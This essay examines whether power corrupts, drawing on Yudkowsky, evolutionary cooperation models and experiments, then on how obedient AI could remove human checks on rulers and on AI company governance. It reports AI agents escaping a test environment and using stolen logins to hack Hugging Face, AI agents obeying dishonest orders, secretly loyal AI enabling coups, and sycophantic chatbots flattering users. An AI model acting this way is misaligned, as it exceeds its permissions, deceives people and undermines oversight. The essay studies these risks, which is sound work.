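The rule forbids cheating, and a companion rule forbids murder, but neither forbids seeking power in other ways, such as standing for election. Yudkowsky supports the rule because he thinks people who follow it will do less harm than people who judge each case for themselves, not because he thinks these acts are wrong whatever their consequences. He imagines being asked whether to push one person in front of a train to save five, and replying that a human being could never be certain enough of the facts. He then admits that this reply would evade the question, because life sometimes forces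 such choices on us.

The rule does not depend on the evolutionary argument. If people who seize power with good intentions usually do harm, the rule is a good one whether the cause is an old adaptation, years of flattery or overconfidence. A commenter pointed out another advantage, which Yudkowsky said he should have seen. Other people can check whether a leader rigged an election much more easily than whether she meant well.

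Yudkowsky says he doesn't steal from banks to fund altruistic projects. His essay found new readers in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give most of his fortune to good causes, and a court later convicted him of defrauding customers. Within days of the collapse, several writers in the effective altruism movement, which Bankman-Fried had supported, linked to the essay. Yudkowsky's rule against stealing for good causes would have forbidden Bankman-Fried to use customers' money whether or not he was sincere.

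Yudkowsky exempts a well-designed AI from the rule because he regards corruption by power as a specific biological adaptation, which would not appear in an AI's code, just as an AI would not bleed. Unlike the rule itself, the exemption depends on his explanation being right. Critics replied that if power corrupts any agent that no longer has to compromise with others, an AI competing with other AIs could be corrupted too. They also pointed out that the AI's programmers are human, so the exemption would not cover them.

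### What if someone worse takes over?

One objection is that if a decent person refuses power, someone else will take it. If everyone is corruptible, a person who knows about the danger should do no worse than the next candidate. A reader's comment on Econlib's *The Acton-Creighton Correspondence* gives the extreme case of Hitler running for chancellor when only you dare to run against him.

Yudkowsky's rule allows you to run against Hitler in an election, because running is not cheating. The objection applies only when you can't keep a terrible person out of power without breaking the rules yourself. Yudkowsky accepts that someone's only ethical choice might in theory be to "grab the crown", but says we should be very sceptical of such a claim.

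The right comparison is between the rival and what you would become in power. Suppose your rule would be worth 100 to the public if you stayed honest and −100 if power corrupted you, with an even chance of each. Its expected value is zero, which is better than a rival worth −50 but worse than a mediocre one worth 20. If your judgement is reliable, it makes sense to replace the first rival but not the second. But in Yudkowsky's account, the revolutionary should distrust his opinion of his rivals. If mediocre rivals look like monsters to him, he will overthrow people who would have governed better than he does.

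These figures also leave out the damage that seizing power does in itself. Rival factions can each tell themselves that the others are worse, and if they all act on this, civil war follows. Refusing power sometimes keeps anyone from having it. If Washington had made himself king, he would have created a throne for successors whose character nobody could have predicted.

Having resisted temptation before is also weak evidence that someone can be trusted with power. The economist Robin Hanson commented that people who know about a temptation like to collect stories of the times they resisted it, and that a new tribal leader may have resisted dozens of times and still abuse his power. Yudkowsky agreed that a few such stories should not persuade anyone to trust a person with a tyrant's power. He said that people who find ways to limit power deserve far more praise than benevolent rulers.

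Someone who takes power to keep out a worse person can follow that advice by giving others the means to remove her, such as a fixed term or a court she does not appoint. If Yudkowsky is right, she should arrange this before she takes office, because afterwards she may sincerely believe it is unnecessary.

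## Does altruism lapse when others can no longer punish or withhold help?

Yudkowsky's account depends on a response to power that evolved because abusing power used to benefit the abuser. A rival account requires no such response, only that people evolved to cooperate with others whose help they needed and who could punish them. Someone with enough power needs nobody in particular and has little to fear, so they may stop cooperating. On this account, a ruler would still treat his generals well, because they can remove him, but neglect peasants, who cannot.

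### Returning favours between unequals

In 1971, Trivers argued that natural selection can favour helping someone who is likely to return the favour. Biologists usually model this as a repeated game in which each player can give up *c* so that the other gains *b*. A player using tit-for-tat helps the first time and then copies the other player's last move. In a group of such players, one who never helps does worse than the rest if the chance of meeting again, *w*, is greater than *c*/*b*. If the helper gives up 4 and the other player gains 10, that chance must be above 40%.

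Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, made the players unequal. The stronger player's help is worth (1 + *g*)*b* and the weaker player's only (1 − *g*)*b*, where *g* is the size of the power gap. Cooperation now lasts only if

*w* > *c* / ((1 − *g*)*b*)

With a gap of 0.5, the stronger player gives up 4 and gets back 5, a gain of 1 per meeting. If he cheats at the first meeting, he gains 5, but the other player never helps him again. So cooperation is worthwhile only if he expects more than five meetings, which requires a chance of meeting again above 80%. At a gap of 0.6, he gets back only the 4 he gives up, and no number of meetings makes cooperation worthwhile. The weaker player would want to continue in either case.

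Colnaghi and colleagues also let people move between strong and weak positions, and tested strategies that depend on who is stronger. These strategies almost never spread in the game above, but they did better in the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on a snowy road. Either driver can clear the road alone, and would rather do that than stay stuck. In this game, a strategy of cooperating with equals and superiors but cheating inferiors spread when the chance of meeting again was low or moderate. A junior employee who followed it would seem thoroughly cooperative to her equals and superiors. After a promotion, the same strategy would lead her to exploit the people now below her.

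The experiments that Colnaghi and colleagues review are mostly consistent with the model. Players cooperate less in unequal games, and those with less to gain from cooperation are more tempted to cheat. But needing a partner less is only one kind of power, and studies of other kinds have had mixed results.

### Partners who can leave

Tit-for-tat players cannot change partners. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that human fairness evolved because people could choose theirs. They give the example of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheat by eating the larger fish's mucus. The larger fish then goes to another cleaner and does not need to punish the cheat, which has already lost a client.

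Foragers can also leave their group. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people in a dispute often move to another camp. Among the Chenchu of India, an aggressive man could usually join only two or three other groups, and perhaps none would keep him for long.

The risk of losing partners could make people cooperate out of self-interest alone. To explain why many people seem to have moral motives as well, Baumard and colleagues imagine two possible partners with equally good records. Bob respects other people's interests when it benefits him, and Ann does so for its own sake. Ann is the safer choice, because Bob will cheat when he thinks he can get away with it. People also pick up clues about each other's motives. In one experiment, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. They thought less of an administrator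 who hesitated, even if he saved the boy.

Bob's strategy is also risky. Suppose he gains 5 each time he secretly cheats, but others find out one time in 50 and he then loses partners worth 500. He loses 10 on average for every 5 he gains, so he would do better to be like Ann. Baumard and colleagues conclude that selection favoured a genuine moral sense because it is the most efficient way to keep a good reputation.

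Power changes this calculation. If Bob's partners cannot leave him, exposure might lose him only 50, so cheating would lose him only 1 on average, and he should start doing it. Ann should stay honest, because her honesty never depended on the calculation. Selection could in principle have given people like Ann a tendency to lose their scruples once nobody could leave or retaliate, which is close to what Yudkowsky proposes. But Boehm's foragers could usually leave and retaliate, so that tendency would rarely have been useful. The partner-choice account therefore predicts that power will expose people like Bob without much changing people like Ann.

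### What counts as a fair share?

Someone who would never cheat can still take too much if they overestimate what they deserve. Baumard and colleagues think our sense of fairness reflects the alternatives people had to working with a particular partner. Suppose two equally skilled hunters kill an animal together, and one could easily beat the other in a fight. If the weaker man could get half the meat by hunting with someone else, the stronger man has to offer him half. If the weaker man has no other partner, even a tenth is better than nothing, and the split depends on who has more power. When everyone has the same alternatives, a person who puts in three times the effort should get three times the reward, however strong the others are.

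Guala (2013), in *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms*, agrees that this explains why small groups of foragers and large modern democracies value fairness, but objects that it cannot explain the much less equal societies that came between them. In his view, norms follow bargaining power, and fairness is a special case. If he is right, a landlord whose tenants cannot leave may sincerely believe he is entitled to most of the harvest, and the tenants may believe it too.

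Some evidence suggests that moral judgements shift in favour of the stronger side. Le Pargneux and Cushman's *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* reports five preregistered experiments with 3,025 Americans. In one scenario, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them must climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam has more bargaining power because he can more easily walk away. Across such scenarios, people thought it less appropriate for the weaker party than for the stronger one to ask the other to do the unpleasant job, or to refuse to do it.

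The participants had nothing at stake, so self-interest cannot explain their answers. They may have thought that whoever gains most should do the unpleasant work, but that rule also favours powerful people, who usually need the deal least. The size of the power gap made no apparent difference, so the results do not suggest that people will excuse more as someone's power grows. A muddy climb is also a much smaller burden than losing most of a harvest to a landlord.

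### When does a person stop cooperating?

A simple inequality combines fear of punishment with concern for others. Suppose that a person cooperates when

*qV* + *ab* ≥ *c*

where *q* is the chance that others will punish them or withdraw help if they don't, *V* is what they would then lose, *b* is the benefit to others, *a* is how much weight they give to that benefit, and *c* is what cooperating costs them. The term *qV* is the strategic reason to cooperate and *ab* is the altruistic one.

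Let *V* be 50, *b* be 30 and *c* be 10. The table shows the left-hand side for three people as power reduces the chance of a penalty.

| Weight given to others | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*a* = 0) | 25, cooperates | 5, stops | 0, stops |
| Some (*a* = 0.2) | 31, cooperates | 11, cooperates | 6, stops |
| More (*a* = 0.4) | 37, cooperates | 17, cooperates | 12, cooperates |

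All three behave the same way while others can hold them to account. When *q* falls to 0.1, the person with no concern for others stops, but the person with *a* = 0.2 continues because 5 + 6 is still more than 10. That person stops only when *q* falls below 0.08. Someone who gives others a weight of at least a third continues even without a threat.

Power can work through the other terms too. A rich employer who can replace any worker within a day has a lower *V*, even if every mistreated worker leaves. Power can also raise *c*, because the person has to give up more to behave well. If a new opportunity raises *c* from 10 to 12, the person with *a* = 0.2 stops cooperating even at *q* = 0.1. In the real-money leader games, selfishness rose most when a more profitable option appeared, which is what a rise in *c* would produce.

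The Brazilian mayors who stole more when they could not stand for re-election are the closest real example of a fall in *q*. Their behavior fits the inequality well, but most of them were not known altruists, so it is weak evidence of what happens to known altruists when *q* falls.

### Enforcers who break their own rules

Powerful people often enforce rules that they break themselves. Evolutionary theorists have asked whether this hypocrisy can last. They start from the premise that punishing others leaves the punisher worse off. Someone who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others does better than someone who does both, so enforcers tend to disappear unless they get something in return, possibly the freedom to cheat.

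Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán modelled this in 2011 with a "corruption game", in which people either cooperate or cheat, and either punish cheats or leave them alone. Punishers who cheat receive a lighter punishment than ordinary cheats. According to a 2010 University of Tennessee press release, *Researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society*, when enforcers had only a little power and corruption, most people cooperated to avoid punishment, and the enforcers kept working because they could evade the law. When enforcers had too much power, cooperation broke down.

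In a later version of the game, whether society benefits from corrupt punishers, who cheat but punish other cheats, depends on how heavily they fine each other. Two cooperators get 2 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 4, and the victim loses 1. Punishing somebody costs 0.2. If punishers fine ordinary cheats 5 but each other only 3, the population settles at about 52% cooperators and 48% corrupt punishers, with an average payoff of about 0.6. That is better than the zero they would get if everyone cheated and nobody punished, but far below the 2 they would get if everyone cooperated. If punishers fine each other only 0.5, corrupt punishers take over completely and everyone loses 0.7 at each meeting, which is worse than having no enforcement.

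Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) found a way out of this half-corrupt society in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*. They kept the four strategies but had cooperators who don't punish give a tiny payment (0.01 in the simulations) to any punisher they meet. The payment could represent the slight rise in status that people gain by getting angry at injustice. When no one cheats, honest punishers now do slightly better than cooperators who don't punish. A society of only honest punishers is stable if both fines are larger than 2, the extra amount a person gains by cheating a cooperator.

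Fines of 5 and 3 meet this condition, so the rules that sustain the half-corrupt society could also sustain an honest one. The outcome depends on where the society starts. Populations that began close to universal cooperation, with few punishers, ended in either general cheating or corruption. Of those that began close to total corruption, up to 80% became honest, and the share was highest when both fines were harsh and nearly equal. Punishing corrupt enforcers far more severely than ordinary cheats worked less well. Even an honest society can eventually collapse by chance if some cooperators stop making the payment.

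*Hypocrisy and Corruption* (Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues, 2018) modelled individuals who differed in power, so that stronger ones could punish more readily and escape punishment more easily. When the differences were large, a powerful and selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic. When power was more equal, altruists punished selfish behaviour together. A selfish person has a reason to punish other cheats, because each one he deters is another cooperator to exploit. He can therefore condemn cheating while he cheats, without the self-deception in Yudkowsky's account.

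Large inequalities of power destroy cooperation in the 2011 model but sustain it in the one by Eldakar and colleagues. In *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026), a group whose punishments were weaker and used more of its own resources needed larger returns from joint work to cooperate as much as a stronger group did. Because the models' results conflict, we cannot use them to work out how much inequality a real society could tolerate and still cooperate. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin point out that countries with more corruption tend to have more crime and less trust. This counts against the idea that corruption supports cooperation, although crime and distrust could also cause corruption.

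Applying these models to people who change is a bigger problem. A corrupt punisher in the corruption game is corrupt from the start, and the strategy spreads because others inherit or copy it. The game can explain why hypocritical enforcers persist, but not why an honest person would become one. The strategy of cheating only inferiors comes closer to explaining such a change, since the same person behaves differently after gaining power.

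### When stronger punishment makes bribery worse

*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) found that strengthening a central authority so that it can punish cheating can backfire when people can bribe the authority.

In their model, groups of five play a public goods game. Each player can pay 1 into a common pot, which the game triples and divides equally among them, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each person does better by keeping their money. Some people contribute and never punish, some cheat, and some stay out of the game for a small fixed income. Peer punishers contribute and personally fine cheats. Pool punishers contribute and also pay 0.7 to a central authority, which fines everyone who doesn't support it, including the peer punishers. Bribers contribute nothing and pay the authority 0.35 to leave them alone, while an honest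 pool punisher pays 1.7 in total.

The table shows how common each strategy is in the long run in a population of 100. The last column adds hybrid punishers, who pay the authority and also fine cheats directly.

| Strategy | Weak authority | Strong authority | Strong authority, with hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute, never punish | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Cheat | 2% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Stay out | 2% | 20% | 0.8% |
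| Peer punisher | 93% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Pool punisher | 1% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Briber | 1% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Hybrid punisher | – | – | 96% |

About 95% of people contribute to the common pot under a weak authority, but only 49% do under a strong one. The strong authority drives out the peer punishers, the only people bribers could not pay off. When citizens can support the authority and still punish cheats themselves, about 98% contribute. Abdallah and colleagues compare these hybrid punishers to citizens who pay taxes but also serve on juries, bring lawsuits and vote against bad incumbents.

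The authority in this model is not a person and takes every bribe because the rules require it. The model therefore assumes that the powerful are corrupt and works out the consequences. Models with different assumptions can produce other results. In *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022), whether strong leaders promote cooperation depends on how much the group can gain from working together.

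Experiments with real people also have mixed results. In a bribery game described in Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire*, allowing bribes cut contributions by 25%, and leaders with stronger punishments were about twice as likely to accept bribes. But in *Building the Leviathan*, group members could give their power to punish to someone else. They tended to give it to cooperators, who mostly punished free riders, and cooperation rose. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that groups tended to leave punishment to their strongest member, who often punished even at a loss.

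So people do not automatically use power over others for their own benefit. In *Building the Leviathan*, selection may explain much of the good behaviour, because the group saw how people behaved before choosing whom to empower. These enforcers also lacked the source of private income that leaders in the bribery game had.

### Does power make people care less about their reputation?

Power could weaken strategic cooperation by making people worry less about what others think of them. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell tested this in three preregistered studies. They expected people who felt powerful to care less about their reputation and people who felt powerless to care more.

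In the first study, participants recalled an experience of power, and in the second, the researchers used material related to the idea of power. Neither method significantly changed how powerful people felt, so these two studies could not test the prediction. In the third study, a modified recall task did make people feel more powerful, but the researchers still found no effect on concern for reputation. Only the third study is therefore evidence against the prediction, and like other priming experiments, it concerns a passing feeling of power.

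The same studies form part of *Power, Reputation, and Cooperation* (Imada, 2022), a doctoral thesis that proposes a "reputational account of power". It reports 14 studies and concludes that other people's power matters more than one's own. In surveys about colleagues and friends, people were more helpful to those who had more power, and concern for reputation helped to explain this. In experiments, Imada put participants into hierarchical groups, where they played economic games with other members. Participants worried more about their reputation, and cooperated more, with members above them than with equals or members below them.

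In three further studies, people treated higher-ranking members of their own group better than outsiders, but treated lower-ranking members no better than outsiders. Their loyalty to the group therefore seemed to depend on how much a fellow member could help or harm them.

This version of the account is more plausible than the one the priming studies tested, and it fits the earlier finding that people put a partner's needs first when the partner has power over them. It could also explain why a ruler might be charming to foreign investors and brutal to prisoners.

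Other evidence counts against the idea that people are good only to those who can hurt them. In the experiment with Dutch millionaires, participants gave more to poor recipients who had no power than to recipients who could punish a selfish offer. In Zhu and colleagues' meta-analysis, feeling powerful seemed to increase help that others could see, which suggests that people who feel powerful may want admiration more.

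### Lost restraint or lost altruism?

In the inequality, a person can stop helping because *qV* falls, which is a lapse of strategic cooperation, or because *a* falls, which is a collapse of altruism. The person with *a* = 0.2 who stops when *q* reaches zero still cares about others as much as before, but that concern was never strong enough on its own to justify a cost of 10.

Restoring that pressure would not show which change had happened. If *q* returns to 0.5, even someone whose concern for others has fallen to zero will cooperate, because 25 is more than 10. Similarly, if a disgraced minister behaves well under a new auditor, we learn that auditing works but not whether he cares about anyone.

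A better test would vary the cost of helping in secret. With no chance of a penalty, a person helps only if *ab* is at least *c*, so *a* equals the most they will pay divided by the benefit to others. Someone with *a* = 0.2 will pay up to 6 to give a stranger 30. Researchers could measure this limit before and after some participants gain power, and at the same times in a comparison group who never gain any. If the newly powerful still pay up to 6 in secret but stop making larger sacrifices they used to make in public, they have lost only a strategic reason to help. If they will no longer pay even 1, their concern for others has fallen to less than a sixth of what it was.

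A person who has become rich may find it easier to give away $6, which would hide a loss of concern for others. The researchers might therefore ask participants to give time or endure discomfort as well as give money. They would also have to make sure participants believed their choices were secret.

In *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour*, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) used a simpler version of this approach to study why people favour their own group. Participants helped more when their decisions were public, and helped members of their own group more than outsiders. But they favoured their own group no more in public than in private, so Everett and colleagues concluded that this preference was real, not a way to impress other members. Researchers could compare public and private decisions in the same way before and after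 people gain power.

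## Would AI free its controllers from the checks on earlier rulers?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Elizabeth I, one of Acton's examples, had her secretaries ask Amias Paulet, the gaoler of Mary, Queen of Scots, to kill Mary quietly. Paulet refused. Mary was formally executed within days anyway, but under a warrant that Elizabeth had signed, which made it much harder for Elizabeth to deny responsibility.

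An obedient AI reliably does what its controller instructs, whatever the controller's values. If such systems could do the work of prison guards, soldiers and clerks, a ruler would no longer depend on people who might refuse. In the inequality *qV* + *ab* ≥ *c*, both the chance of a penalty (*q*) and its size (*V*) would fall, leaving little to restrain the ruler except concern for others.

### What rulers needed other people for

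In March 1920, soldiers supporting Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, seized Berlin without a fight. Kapp declared himself chancellor, but workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and central bank officials refused to give him money. He could not govern without their cooperation, and he fled after four days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence may do more than elections to keep governments in line with what people want. Governments need workers to produce wealth, taxpayers who mostly pay without being forced, and soldiers and police who follow orders. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they might stage a coup or stand aside during an uprising. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocrats who wanted a modern economy had to educate their people, and both countries became democracies about two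 generations later.

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government needs its people less. A government funded by oil can do without most taxes and use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens of such states tend to be less involved in politics and their governments less responsive. However, Norway, which had strong institutions before it found its large oil reserves, remains a democracy. Losing one check may therefore do less damage where others are already in place.

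The old checks were also uneven. Stalin depended on millions of workers, soldiers and officials, and still killed huge numbers of people. Slave owners needed labour as much as any employer, but they could get it by force. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate, and a minority that supplies few soldiers or taxes may get no protection. So the check that AI would remove had already failed to protect many people.

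### How AI could replace them

Suppose wages make up 60% of national income, roughly the American figure, and the government taxes all income at the same rate. If a third of workers went on strike, the government would lose 20% of its revenue, before counting lost profits. If AI had cut the wage share to 6%, the same strike would reduce revenue by only 2% and production might hardly fall, so the government would have more reason to look after its data centres than its schools.

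AI could replace police officers and soldiers by running surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. A government could also use it to predict protests and stop them before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems used in place of officials would not take bribes or build their own power bases, if rulers can control them. Citizens might therefore meet less petty corruption, but there might also be fewer people able to object to what the ruler does. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complex that people would struggle to use them against the state.

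In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use such systems to seize power. A head of government might order military AI to act against parliament, and the AI would comply if its makers had built it simply to obey its commander. A company's chief executive might secretly train AI to be loyal to him, then sell it to the army. If AI systems built their successors, they could pass this loyalty on. A group with sole access to the most capable systems, even for a few months, could also use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else.

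Replacing people matters so much because large plots are hard to keep secret. If a plot needs *n* people, and each has an independent chance *p* of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. If AI does the work of 490 of them, the chance rises to about 90%.

Real conspirators watch each other, so their choices are not independent. Copies of one AI model are even less independent, and if one obeys or refuses an order, the others will probably do the same. A thousand soldiers will almost certainly include some who object to firing on a crowd, but a thousand copies of an AI may all obey or all refuse.

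Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove the checks on rulers without anyone plotting it. They expect companies and governments to hand work to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do. In their account, the leaders freed from these checks may lose control too. Politicians could come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what those laws mean, until they made few real decisions themselves.

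Nobody has yet carried out a coup this way, so both arguments extrapolate from what AI might do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that institutions will give AI these jobs, which depends on political choices as well as what the technology can do.

AI would also have to be obedient, and current systems are not reliably so. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. A ruler who replaced his generals with systems like these would have to fear the systems instead.

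### Rivals, governments and AI that refuses

One reply is that no single group will control AI. If several developers have systems of similar strength, each could use them to detect and resist a rival's attempt to take over. This would help most against a company with a short lead and would do less to protect people whose ruler already controls their country. American power, for example, limited what Soviet leaders could do abroad but gave little protection to Soviet citizens. Rivalry also gives every developer a reason to skip precautions that would slow it down.

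Governments can also overrule companies. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). This is good evidence that states can still check the power of AI developers.

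But a government that can take a model off the market might also be able to seize control of it. The government's power over AI companies makes a coup by a company's chief executive less likely, but it does not prevent one by a president. Judges, officials and soldiers still restrain the president, but AI might replace them.

Developers could instead train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Paulet did. This could work better than relying on human conscience, because every copy of a well-trained model would refuse. But it could fail completely if whoever controls the training removes the refusal or adds a secret exception. Legality is also an imperfect test, because a ruler who controls the legislature can make abuses lawful. The more freely an AI refuses orders on its own judgement, the harder it is to correct when that judgement is wrong.

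### Do machines refuse less often than people?

Experiments on small frauds give some idea of how people and AI systems respond to dishonest orders. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, first tested the people giving the orders. Participants were paid for ten private die rolls, earning one cent for a reported one, two cents for a reported two, and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them. The table shows roughly how many were honest in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants.

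| How the participant reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who reported only sixes would earn 60. So most people with the dial were dishonest for an expected gain of at most 25 cents. Köbis and colleagues think people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to say exactly how. A minister could do something similar by telling an AI system to cut welfare spending by a tenth, without asking whose payments it would stop.

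Rulers can also be vague with human staff, though, by dropping hints. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human and an AI agent. People requested at least some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not request significantly more from AI agents than from human ones. In a similar experiment on tax, participants did request slightly more cheating from AI. They wanted AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

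The agents differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. AI agents carried out about 95% in the die-roll experiment and 60% in the tax experiment. A difference remained when AI agents received the instructions written for humans and humans received those written for AI. People were therefore ready to refuse even in a game played for cents, and Kulveit and colleagues see this readiness as a check on governments.

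The researchers also tried adding warnings, and the most effective was an outright ban on misreporting, placed after the participant's own instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well, and the newer models were swayed less by warnings than GPT-4, the oldest one. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current AI. But the ban worked because someone other than the person cheating had added it, and a ruler who controls an AI system can decide which warnings it receives.

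In another of their experiments, people could choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If leaders choose in the same way, they may prefer AI that obeys bad orders to AI that refuses them. However, 74% of participants in the experiments with written instructions said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

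### Would flattering AI make leaders worse?

AI could also replace advisers who point out a leader's mistakes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from an online forum whose members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

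In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to approve or to disapprove of what they had done. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also less willing to make amends, for example by apologising, by about half a point, or 10%. In experiments with imagined conflicts, willingness was 21% to 28% lower. When people wrote letters to the other person, 75% of the disapproving chatbot's users apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the approving chatbot's users.

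These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes studies that included a neutral chatbot. They found that flattering AI made people less satisfied with their dealings with other humans, which is a different outcome from refusing to apologise.

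Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that the flattering reply came from a human. It affected their judgement as much as it affected the judgement of participants who thought it came from AI, although participants trusted a human more. Flattering courtiers may therefore have harmed a king's judgement as much as a chatbot would. AI could make things worse if it flattered leaders who now have blunt colleagues, or better if leaders who could not find an honest adviser asked it to argue against them.

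Knowing about the flattery might not protect a leader. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about their own conflicts. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot, but it did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends.

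*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence. The AI in its experiment flattered users, yet talking to it made their choices more accurate on average where there was a right answer. It also made different people's choices more alike, though less so when the researchers made the AI more flattering. So advice can be both flattering and useful, but the gain in accuracy may not extend to questions whose answers the AI can't look up, such as whether to apologise to a friend or release a political prisoner.

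Studies of ordinary users are weak evidence about rulers, whatever the results. The participants had no power over anyone. They were cheating for cents or thinking about one personal quarrel, and the researchers mostly measured their intentions within minutes of a single conversation. A head of government has more to gain from cheating, and much more to lose if caught. Years of deference may have made such a person easier to flatter, or so used to flattery that a chatbot makes no difference. The finding that AI agents will carry out dishonest orders applies more readily to rulers, because it does not depend on who gives the order.

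### AI companies as test cases

The people who run AI companies are closer to the rulers in question. OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They were already worried about who would control the technology. In a 2017 email later disclosed in a lawsuit, co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned fellow co-founder Elon Musk that the company structure they were discussing could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over highly capable AI.

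OpenAI, a non-profit, created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing, and limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. In October 2025, it removed the limits on investors' returns and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors.

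The founders were already discussing a for-profit company in 2017, before they had much money or power to corrupt them. They expected to need billions of dollars to keep up with Google, and a non-profit could not easily raise that much. If they sincerely believed that the world would be safer with them in the lead, they might have made the same changes without any change in their motives. But Yudkowsky would also expect a sincere revolutionary to hold that belief.

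Several safety staff left the leading companies in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed there, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but thought that current models posed little risk. Both men take the danger very seriously, so their different choices look more like an honest disagreement about what to do than a difference in how much they care.

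David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care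 to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements whether the researchers are right that OpenAI punished the kind of insider who might expose a dangerous project, or whether it enforced a rule that any company with valuable secrets would need, as OpenAI's account suggests. Even if the researchers are right, managers may have acted out of fear of falling behind, without coming to care any less about safety.

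It is hard to tell from any of these cases whether power changed the founders, because nobody measured their motives before they had it and there is no matching group of founders who never gained any. Companies that refused to compete for money have mostly dropped out, so the ones that remain would look commercially minded even if no individual had changed. A company that has to satisfy investors, keep ahead of rivals and obey a government that can withdraw its products may also break a promise for reasons that have little to do with its leaders' characters.

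Decisions that give rivals no advantage would be better evidence. A chief executive can cite competition as an excuse for releasing models quickly, but not for keeping the power to dismiss the directors who are supposed to supervise them. If a leader resisted limits on their personal authority even when every rival had accepted the same limits, competition would be a poor explanation, though the leader could still honestly believe that the limits were unwise.

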